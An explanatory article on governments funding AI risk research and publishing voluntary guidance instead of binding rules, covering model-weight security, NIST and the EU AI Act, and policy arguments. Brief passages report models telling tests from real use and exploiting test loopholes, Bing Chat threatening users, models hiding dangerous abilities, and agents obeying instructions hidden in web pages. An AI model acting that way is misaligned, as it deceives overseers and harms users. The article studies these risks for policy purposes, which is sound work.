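# Government funding of AI risk research and published best practices as alternatives to prescriptive rules

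## What research funding and best-practice guidance are, and how they differ from rules

Funding research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and publishing best practices are two ways a government can try to make AI safer without ordering developers to do anything. Public money pays researchers to find out how AI systems fail and which precautions work. A public body then publishes advice that developers may follow or ignore. The usual alternative is a prescriptive rule, which is a binding requirement, set before any harm occurs, that specifies what a developer must or may not do. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build.

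Research funding covers grants to universities, contracts with companies and the state's own laboratories. It places duties only on those who take the money. Best-practice guidance is a public document that recommends how to manage a risk and carries no penalty of its own. However, a judge or a large customer may later attach a penalty that the agency which wrote the document never intended.

### One risk under each instrument

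The theft of a model's weights shows how research funding and best-practice guidance differ from rules. An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, which are set during training. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, calls all of these numbers "weights". Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief who copies the file avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions on use. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

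A legislature could respond with a rule. For example, it might limit how many employees at each developer of powerful models can access the weights, and fine any company that exceeded the limit. The main reason for such a rule is that it binds careless companies as well as careful ones. But it also fixes in law a judgement about which precautions matter. The legislature could instead require a result, such as security good enough to stop organised criminals, and let companies decide how to achieve it. Someone would still have to work out what such security consists of.

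RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, for a study of how to protect AI models' weights from attackers. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, RAND identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights. It also defined five security levels for defending against attackers who range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. In 2024 no developer could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and the necessary hardware and isolated networks might take five years to develop. RAND thought it was unclear whether anyone would begin that work unprompted. Public money could plausibly fund it, though the state is not the only possible funder, since RAND paid for its own study with gifts from supporters.

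Guidance would give the people who run the servers what researchers already know. RAND's list of urgent measures is similar to what a government might publish. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outsiders to attack the defences as a real thief would. A follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applied the same method to the techniques behind AI models. It describes its framework as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The framework sets out what an organisation would probably need to do if it wanted to protect a given secret from a given class of attacker. The organisation still decides whether to protect the secret, whereas a rule would take that decision away.

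### Standards, commitments, codes and soft law

Guidance is a form of what lawyers call soft law, which covers any programme that sets expectations of conduct that government does not directly enforce. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, the lawyer Pasqua includes documents as different as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the internal ethics charters of technology companies. The table distinguishes the types of soft law that people most often confuse.

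| Instrument | Who writes it | What a developer risks by ignoring it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-practice guidance | Usually a public agency | Nothing directly | The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Technical standard | A standards body, usually with industry members | Failing an audit or losing a certificate | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages AI |
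| Voluntary commitment | A named company, often with a government | Embarrassment, but no legal penalty for breaking the promise itself | The promises that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 |
| Code of practice or conduct | A government or group of governments, often with industry | Depends on whether a law stands behind the code | The European Union's code for general-purpose AI |

Guidance differs from a technical standard mostly in precision. An agency can recommend that a company "limit access" to its model weights, but an auditor needs to know how many people may have access, on which systems, and what records to ask for. A commitment differs from both because whoever makes it can break it, whereas a company that ignores a recommendation has broken no promise.

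Codes of practice are harder to classify. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, compares the EU's code for general-purpose AI with harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies and which appear in the EU's Official Journal. A company that meets a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it has met the corresponding part of the law. The Commission presents its code as a comparable tool for compliance, but the code gives no such presumption. The Commission had also not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

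### How voluntary a document is

Guidance can therefore be voluntary to different degrees. A company that never reads a leaflet on a ministry's website loses nothing, but the pressure to comply grows once a buyer takes an interest. According to NIST, its AI institute has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the US federal purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. A developer can decline any test, but it will lose a customer by doing so if test results come to decide contracts.

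Courts can give optional guidance more force. In a negligence case, the judge or jury asks whether the defendant met the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects; a party that falls below it and causes harm is negligent. Suppose thieves take a model's weights and use them to injure someone, and the victim sues the developer. If four hundred employees could copy the file when a government document had recommended a few dozen, that document could help the victim win, even though following it was optional. Legislatures can also give guidance more force by creating a safe harbour, a provision that protects a company from some liability if it followed named guidance. The presumption of conformity in EU law is among the stronger forms of this pressure. A company may disregard a harmonised standard, but it then has to show in some other way that it obeyed the law.

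So it tells a reader little to learn that a document is voluntary. One also has to ask who else relies on it.

### Why the two policies go together

Research that stays in a journal protects nobody, and guidance without research behind it is guesswork under an official letterhead. NIST joins the two in its account of its own work. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a page that the agency revised in September 2026, runs from research and development through testing to guidelines and the application of best practices. (The odd title has a simple explanation, which comes below.)

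In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss what organisations should do when an AI system is attacked or causes harm. It published the findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists revising the agency's existing guidelines on cybersecurity incidents as future work. NIST cannot make companies change what they do, however. That requires pressure from a customer, an insurer, a court, a worried public or the prospect of a law.

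Well-funded research can still give poor answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that pre-release tests had become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risk arrives slowly, so governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Research funding is an attempt to shorten the wait for evidence, but it can't eliminate it.

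Writing the findings down can also take too long. In May 2023, the EU asked its standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research counts only one finished harmonised standard by October 2026. The standards were meant to support a binding law, and their absence was one reason lawmakers postponed the law's high-risk provisions. Rules therefore share this weakness, because a broadly worded rule depends on a written account of good practice almost as much as a voluntary scheme does.

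Adoption looks like the step most likely to fail. RAND judged in 2024 that companies could carry out most of its urgent security measures within about a year, and that frontier developers had not yet fully done so. Ignorance may explain part of that gap, since the list was new, but most of the measures would have been familiar to a security engineer. Pasqua values soft law as a "living laboratory" in which governments try out ideas before they legislate, but concedes that firms may ignore guidelines when commercial pressure is strong. However, Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A published framework is evidence that a company has accepted an expectation, but weaker evidence of what the company does in practice.

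### From 2023 to December 2026

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Named companies made commitments that summer. President Biden met AI executives on 21 July and issued an executive order on 30 October (Groll and Vasquez, 2023, *White House executive order on AI seeks to address security risks*). The order went beyond advice by requiring developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government.

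In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced an institute of the same name, inside NIST. These were the first government institutes for testing AI models and studying their risks. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described CAISI as shifting its attention towards the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

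The second American change was in vocabulary. An executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the federal medical research agency, shows that the new term keeps the old statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, including an ordinary spam filter. The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its official page, lists its tasks as developing guidelines, making voluntary testing agreements with developers and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign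 governments.

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, is the clearest example of the prescriptive approach. It sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, and a longer set of high-risk uses, such as scoring exams and sorting job applications. A separate chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Pasqua traces the Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and delayed parts of it.

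Washington moved the other way. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and in December 2025 he issued an order that sought to limit states' power to regulate AI. Voluntary arrangements then multiplied. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported more than 40 completed assessments. An executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework for government access to the most capable models before release and said it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Duball's *White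 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the text acknowledged the steps might later become law.

The government has continued to publish guidance. On 24 November CAISSI opened NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment. The draft covers how to measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2023 framework.

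As of December 2026, the US federal government relies on testing agreements, guidance and company promises, while some states, including California, have binding laws on frontier AI. Britain tests models through its institute and has no general AI statute. The EU has enforced most of the AI Act since August 2026, but the Act's rules for high-risk systems will not fully apply until August 2028.

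## Deciding whether a risk calls for guidance or for binding rules

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union chose different policies on frontier AI despite having much the same evidence. They disagree partly about what to do when evidence is limited. People who favour research and guidance think that a government which doesn't yet understand a risk will probably write a bad rule and then be stuck with it. People who favour binding rules answer that companies have weak incentives to look for dangers in their own products, so a government that waits for evidence may wait a long time.

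### The case for research and guidance first

In early 2024 Dean Ball, then at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, argued that it was too early for prescriptive legislation on AI. Ball wrote in The Hill's *The case for federally funded AI research* that researchers could not explain how even small models learn or why they fail, and could not predict what the next generation would be able to do. For example, academics poorly understood when models memorise text, although the New York Times had sued OpenAI on the theory that ChatGPT memorises its articles. OpenAI might find out, but it would have little reason to publish the answer if nobody could fully eliminate memorisation. Ball therefore wanted Congress to fund open research and require transparency.

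A rule can also backfire if its writers don't understand the risk. Suppose a government bans developers from using any data about race. A model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban may stop the developer from checking whether it does. Coglianese and Crum (2025) give this example in *Leashes, not guardrails*, though they do want a different kind of regulation. Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin (2025) went further, telling the White House in *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy* that there was very little evidence about whether to regulate AI at all.

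Claims that we don't know enough about a risk go out of date, so they need to be dated. Ball called AI-assisted bioweapons "highly speculative" in 2024, and by mid-2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their assessments of that risk from their own models. The higher assessments don't prove that a particular rule would work.

Law professor Kevin Frazier proposes a "research-regulation cycle" in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024). A government first funds research into a technology's risks and turns the findings into recommendations. Regulators then act on the recommendations and pay for research into whatever remains unresolved. Frazier's model is car safety in the United States, where insurers and local governments collect accident reports. Two bodies, one run by insurers and one by the federal government, use the reports to design crash tests. Regulators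 update the safety standards, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests.

The history of the car suggests that research makes for better rules, but it doesn't show that rules should wait for research, because for decades nobody did the research. As Frazier admits, people discovered the dangers of cars mostly through bad luck, and insurers began testing only after they realised that safer cars would mean fewer claims. Frazier concludes that risk research rarely earns a private return and usually needs public money. A government that postpones rules to wait for research, but doesn't fund it, delays the rules without doing anything to improve them.

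Legislatures are also slow. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, discusses this "pacing problem" in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Around 2006, Marchant heard people insist that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to it. An agency can publish guidance in the meantime and withdraw advice that fails, without a legislative vote. But such guidance is often weak. Marchant and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, compiled 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. Slow legislatures are also a reason to start drafting laws early. If a statute takes five years, a government that waits for proof before drafting will go unprotected for five years after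 it has the proof.

A rule may fit only the technology that existed when it was drafted. Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Shaping the AI Revolution*, recommends regulating conduct instead of models, since ideas about fraud or theft change far more slowly than software does. President Biden's executive order and SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Wallsten and colleagues called that number arbitrary. It may well be, but that matters more if crossing the threshold gets a model banned, which could do real damage, than if the company only has to report the model, which adds some unnecessary paperwork.

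### Lock-in, incumbents and people who did no harm

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against restricting AI in advance in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control, comparable to electricity or the internet. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, through policies such as requiring licences to build models or banning open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They argue that such policies leave the market to a few companies that can satisfy the licensing authority, and leave society with a single line of defence, which fails if a thief copies the weights or training becomes cheap.

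The argument that regulation favours incumbents is strong against licences but weaker against other rules. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over more customers than a small one can, so any fixed requirement favours large companies. But a legislature can exempt everyone except the handful of companies that build frontier models, so that the burden falls on the incumbents.

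The record on lock-in is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan fear "a permanent expansion of government powers", but court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back one of their own examples, American control of encryption. The US government had restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed access for itself to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order after less than fifteen months, and the EU delayed parts of its AI Act before they had fully applied. Some rules are evidently easy to repeal, but a statute with an agency and an industry of auditors built around it is probably harder to remove than an executive order.

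Kapoor and Narayanan make the fairness objection most clearly in their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI develops dangerous abilities even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated. It falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by emergency declaration. The more of these marks an intervention has, the more justification it needs. An emergency decree banning a model's release has all three, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan place a rumoured order on voluntary testing before release low on the scale.

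Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it, over restrictions on AI models. When computer worms spread across the internet, software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their code automatically and got better at distributing fixes, while nobody restricted access to computers. For biological attacks, resilience would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan add that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain a few months at most.

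However, resilience also costs money, and much of the cost falls on people who did no harm. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals and power grids among the places that need better defences, and they count it in resilience's favour that AI companies don't pay. But a hospital that has to rebuild its computer systems because new models can find flaws in them is no more to blame than the company that built the models, and arguably less. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the US federal government isn't known for doing well. They expect that if it fails to invest, it will be forced into the extraordinary measures they oppose.

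They are also more open to binding rules than the word "normal" might suggest. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, by funding research on subjects such as how criminals actually use AI, but they accept that monitoring AI in use may require regulation. They list policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers.

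### The case for binding rules

Research can reduce ignorance, but companies take risks for other reasons too. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses part of its investment, but it does not pay for the harm the thieves do to other people with the model unless a court makes it. It will therefore tend to buy only enough security to protect its own business, even if its engineers have read every official recommendation. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and it is the standard justification for regulating pollution.

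Competition can discourage developers from following voluntary guidance. If one developer spends an extra three months on tests and its rival does not, the rival reaches customers first. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had slashed the time it allowed for safety testing. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has suggested that the current companies should define reasonable boundaries for AI. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* responds that social media companies had much the same freedom for 20 years, and that the results include invasions of privacy and the spread of lies. Even Marchant, who prefers soft law, concedes that guidance works best where every company has a reason to follow it, and that following it may require AI companies to give up profitable techniques for manipulating users.

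A rule that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, at least within one country. Opponents reply that it doesn't bind foreign rivals, who may catch up while domestic companies work to comply. This is a serious objection to a ban or a long pause, but a weaker one to a precaution that delays a developer by a few weeks.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against waiting for more evidence about AI, because the evidence is biased in ways that waiting won't correct. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly measure a model's general ability. A clean record can also mislead.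 The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch, and the earlier successes made it easier for engineers to discount the warnings.

Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. They print three quotations that are hard to tell apart with the subject blanked out, and invite readers to guess the source of each. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047.

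The comparison is good rhetoric but flawed evidence, because tobacco and fossil fuels are cases in which the alarm turned out to be right. Kapoor and Narayanan chose encryption, where the restrictions now look like a mistake. Both sides are reasoning from cases whose outcomes they already know. People were wrong to demand more proof about cigarettes in 1965 and right to demand it about the dangers of encryption in the 1990s, though they may have used the same words. The resemblance therefore shows that a call for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it doesn't show that this one is.

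Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. A substantive rule, such as a ban on a food ingredient, restricts what a company may make or sell. A process rule, such as a nutrition labeling requirement, makes the company study, record or disclose something. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing information.

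Voluntary disclosure may fail to produce information about risks because lawyers advise companies to be careful about writing down dangers. An injured customer's lawyer can later show the document to a jury, so a developer that investigates its own model thoroughly and keeps honest notes may end up worse off in court than one that never looked. Requiring both developers to assess risks and keep the results removes the choice of whether to investigate and keep records.

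### Binding duties with flexible methods

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for AI policy, which include requiring developers to register frontier models, commission outside risk assessments, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. The first objective is a government institute that studies risks and collects good practices which developers are encouraged to follow, so they see voluntary guidance as part of the same programme as binding requirements. They respond to concerns about the burden on developers by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised some of the most demanding measures. Against the objection that disclosure leads to heavier regulation later, they argue that this would happen only if the information persuaded people.

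The second answer is sound in principle but a little hasty, because information can mislead as well as persuade, and a legislature may react badly to one alarming incident report. The first answer works well for large developers, but less well for a small one that has made no such promises and would have to hire staff to keep them.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors had been more cautious in 2024, arguing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found the group's milestones too vague to tell whether anyone had met them. They also objected that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not list; a later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. The two groups are closer than this exchange suggests, since Bommasani's group also called for registration, testing, incident reporting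 and monitoring, and left open what part regulators should play. Its members have since developed an approach that uses policy to produce evidence faster.

Under that approach, governments would encourage testing before release, require large developers to publish more about their safety practices, and track harm once a model is in use. They would also protect independent researchers, who often have to defeat a model's safeguards to measure how easily criminals could misuse it. Many companies' terms of service forbid this, so researchers can lose access or face a lawsuit for doing work that is widely seen as lacking. A legal protection for good-faith research costs the state almost nothing and doesn't restrict what developers can build.

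Coglianese and Crum start instead with a duty to manage risk. Their title contrasts a guardrail, which holds traffic to a fixed path, with a leash, which gives a dog some freedom while someone holds the other end. The leash stands for management-based regulation, in which the law requires each company to identify the ways its system could cause harm, write a plan to prevent that harm, carry out the plan and keep revising it. The company chooses the precautions, and auditors or regulators may inspect the results. A regulator can add a few fixed rules where the right answer is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line to a user who asks how to harm themselves.

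Legislators have used this method where factories differ too much for one set of instructions. Coglianese and Crum cite studies which found that toxic air pollution fell in American states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illness declined after planning requirements for food producers took effect. These results are encouraging, but they come from easier problems. Food scientists know which bacteria make people ill, and health agencies can track the number of patients. There is no way to count the catastrophes that a frontier developer's plan has prevented, so a regulator would have to judge the plan by reading it.

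A detailed plan can also miss an important risk. Coglianese and Crum discuss the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but never settled on what she was, and the human supervisor was allegedly watching television on a phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. But only a reviewer who already suspected that darkness was the problem would have done so. That knowledge has to come from research, and a company writing its plan will look for it in published guidance.

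### Shavell's four tests

The choice between rules and guidance depends partly on what the courts would do if the government did nothing. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) compared two ways of making people careful. Regulation sets requirements before an accident, and liability makes people pay after one. He identified four considerations that determine which works better.

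One test is whether companies or the state know more about the risk. If companies know more, liability has the advantage, because it lets them choose the precautions. Frontier developers know far more than any agency about how they train and test their models, but they don't fully understand the models, and the state is better informed on some subjects. A government that tracks foreign intelligence services knows more about who might steal a model's weights, and probably more about biological weapons. This test therefore favours liability when the risk is an ordinary product failure, but the result is much less clear for threats to national security.

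Regulation is easier to justify when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though society as a whole would be $800 million better off. The largest AI companies could pay for most imaginable accidents, but none could pay for a catastrophe.

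Companies also take less care if they expect to escape a lawsuit. When a chatbot defames a named person, the victim has the text and knows whom to sue. It is much harder to prove that a criminal could not have written malicious software without a particular model, especially an open-weight model running on the criminal's own computer. It is harder still to prove what caused harm that built up gradually across several products. A London coroner found that social media had contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old girl who had seen recommended posts about self-harm on more than one platform. Coglianese and Crum, who describe the case, note that it is difficult to establish a precise cause in any one death. This test therefore also favours regulation for misuse and diffuse harm.

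The last consideration is administrative cost. Courts examine a company's behaviour only after somebody has been hurt, so nobody pays to inspect the many companies that hurt no one. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell 2012) treats this as a basic strength of negligence law. The saving is large if a government would otherwise have to inspect thousands of companies, such as every business that uses AI, but small for frontier models, which only a few companies build.

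Together, the tests support liability for everyday harm that victims can trace, and some form of regulation for rare disasters and for misuse by third parties. Shavell similarly thought the state should directly constrain serious hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), found that neither instrument alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little and companies escape some of the cost of the harm they cause.

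However, a regulator cannot use the tests to determine what to require. A state may have strong reasons to regulate to prevent the theft of model weights and still not know which precautions would stop a foreign intelligence service. Research helps answer that question, and in the meantime courts can compare a defendant's conduct with published guidance.

### A two-period example

An example with invented numbers shows when it is better to wait. Suppose developers have begun letting AI agents work for days without human review, and nobody knows whether this is dangerous. With probability p, the practice is dangerous and causes harm worth 40 in each of two periods. A mandate forbidding it removes all the harm but forfeits benefits worth 10 per period. Research costs 1 and reveals whether the practice is dangerous before the second period begins.

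If a government imposes the mandate at once and also funds research, the mandate costs 10 in the first period and the research costs 1. The government keeps the mandate in the second period only if the practice proves dangerous, which has probability p, so that period adds 10p on average and the total is 11 + 10p. If the government funds research but waits to impose the mandate, the research costs 1 and the expected harm in the first period is 40p. It imposes the mandate in the second period only if the practice proves dangerous, which again adds 10p on average, for a total of 1 + 50p. The two totals are equal when 40p = 10, or p = 25%.

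| Policy | Expected cost | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate now, research, repeal if safe | 11 + 10p | 12 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| Wait, research, mandate if dangerous | 1 + 50p | 6 | 13.5 | 20 |
| Mandate that nobody can repeal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the government can never repeal the mandate, it pays 20 whatever the research finds, so waiting costs less as long as 1 + 50p is below 20, which means p below 38%. Lock-in is therefore a reason to wait, but in this example it changes the decision only when p is between 25% and 38%. A legislature can also weaken the lock-in by giving a rule an expiry date or by agreeing beforehand which findings would start or end the rule.

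The break-even is 38% only if research always produces an answer in time. If the chance of that is 50%, a government that waits may have to impose the mandate in the second period without knowing whether it is necessary, and the break-even falls to about 31%.

Research is usually worth its cost whether the government acts or waits. Without it, the government must choose in the second period between a guaranteed cost of 10 and an expected harm of 40p. With it, the government pays 10 only if the practice is dangerous. At p = 25%, research that costs 1 cuts the expected cost in the second period from 10 to 2.5, a saving of 7.5. The research is worth funding as long as p is between about 3% and 90%. But it has no value for this decision if a mandate that nobody can repeal is already in place, because the findings can't change the policy.

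Guidance can strengthen the case for waiting. If provisional advice persuades the developers who can stop the practice most cheaply to do so in the first period, it might remove half the expected harm at a cost of only 2. Waiting would then cost 2 + 20p in that period instead of 40p, and the break-even with a repealable mandate would rise from 25% to 40%. If the advice removes only a quarter of the harm because the most dangerous developers ignore it, the break-even rises only to about 27%, so advice that mostly reaches careful companies gives little reason to delay a rule.

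Irreversible harm has the opposite effect. Suppose damage that starts in the first period continues in the second whatever the government does, as it might after someone publishes a dangerous model's weights. The loss from waiting is then 80p, and research that arrives after the first period is too late to help. The break-even drops from 25% to about 16% with a repealable mandate, and from 38% to 25% with a permanent one. Resilience matters here too, because limiting the continuing damage reduces the loss from waiting.

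Increasing the possible harm has a much larger effect. If it is 1,000 a period instead of 40, the mandate is worth imposing at p = 1% even without irreversible damage, or at about 2% if nobody can repeal it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI catastrophes. They argue that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no comparable record for AI, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They favor policies that remain useful if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

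Their objection is strongest when the stakes are highest. When the break-even probability is 25%, someone who puts the danger at 2% and someone who puts it at 10% can agree to wait. When it is 1%, forecasters who put the danger at 0.1% and 10% will want opposite policies, and they may still disagree after a year of research. A process rule is easier for both to accept because it costs far less than a ban and may produce evidence that changes one of their minds.

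## Choosing which AI risk research to fund and how to pay for it

Public money for AI safety does the most good where companies have little reason to spend their own. Suppose a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability would cost £1 million to develop and would save each of five developers £400,000. Together they would save £2 million, so the work is worth doing. But no developer will spend £1 million to save £400,000, and each would prefer to wait until a rival publishes the method. Economists would call the method a public good, meaning that everyone can use it freely once it exists. Ian Hogarth, chair of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), used the term for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*.

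A developer also has little reason to pay for findings that a competitor or an injured customer's lawyer could use against it. But companies do pay for plenty of safety research, because much of it improves the product. Customers don't want a chatbot that invents facts, or an agent that obeys instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* suggests a sensible division of labour. Labs like OpenAI are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but they have no particular advantage in much conceptual and theoretical work. OpenAI adds that today's main methods may fail on later models, so it matters that people outside the labs try different ones.

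The British government has been less careful about the distinction. When it launched an alignment fund in July 2025, it argued in the press release *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". If so, the companies that sell AI stand to earn a great deal from a solution, and taxpayers may be paying for research that those companies would have funded anyway. The case for public money is stronger for research that protects people who aren't customers, or that might show a profitable model to be unsafe.

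### Deciding whether a grant is worth making

The basic test is additionality, meaning whether the research would have happened without public money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) seeks "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding" for its Challenge Fund, a programme of small grants, according to its *Grants* page. Few applicants will admit that their research would go ahead anyway, so a funder gets better evidence by checking later what happened to the proposals it narrowly rejected. If two-thirds of those teams found other money and did the work, probably only about a third of the funded projects were additional. At £300,000 per grant, the funder would then have spent about £900,000 for each additional project.

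A government that intends to publish guidance also needs research that can inform it. An official drafting advice on testing models before release has to know how often a test misses a dangerous ability and how many hours testers need to spend looking for one. Studies that answer these questions may not interest academics much, but they can be more useful to the official than a brilliant theory of how neural networks learn, which may not affect the guidance for a decade. Still, if a funder required every grant to be useful for guidance, long-range work would get too little money, and companies are unlikely to fund it either. It makes more sense to reserve part of the budget for questions that the guidance writers have asked and to award the rest on scientific merit.

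Safety research may also speed up dangerous capabilities. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have a grant from the AI Security Institute to study optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. They want to make the outcome of training easier to predict and steer. They will also test whether a technical change can make training converge faster and improve performance, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Faster training helps every developer, including careless ones. The grant may still be worthwhile, since nobody can control a process they can't predict, but a funder should weigh that risk before awarding it.

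A funder should also decide in advance how to handle results that might be dangerous to publish, such as methods for defeating safeguards. But keeping results secret prevents other researchers from building on them.

### What public research money has produced in other fields

Most of the good evidence on research funding comes from medicine. Sampat, in *Taking Stock*, calls biomedical research perhaps the best case for studying the subject, because researchers can trace American government grants to scientific papers, papers to patents, and patents to drugs. But funders favour promising fields, so a funded field might have produced the same patents without the money.

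*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of scientists score applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so which of them get funded is close to random. Within a narrow band around the cutoff, half of a research area's applications would be funded on average, so an area with seven out of ten funded received a windfall. The paper uses these windfalls to estimate how much private patenting followed from the extra money.

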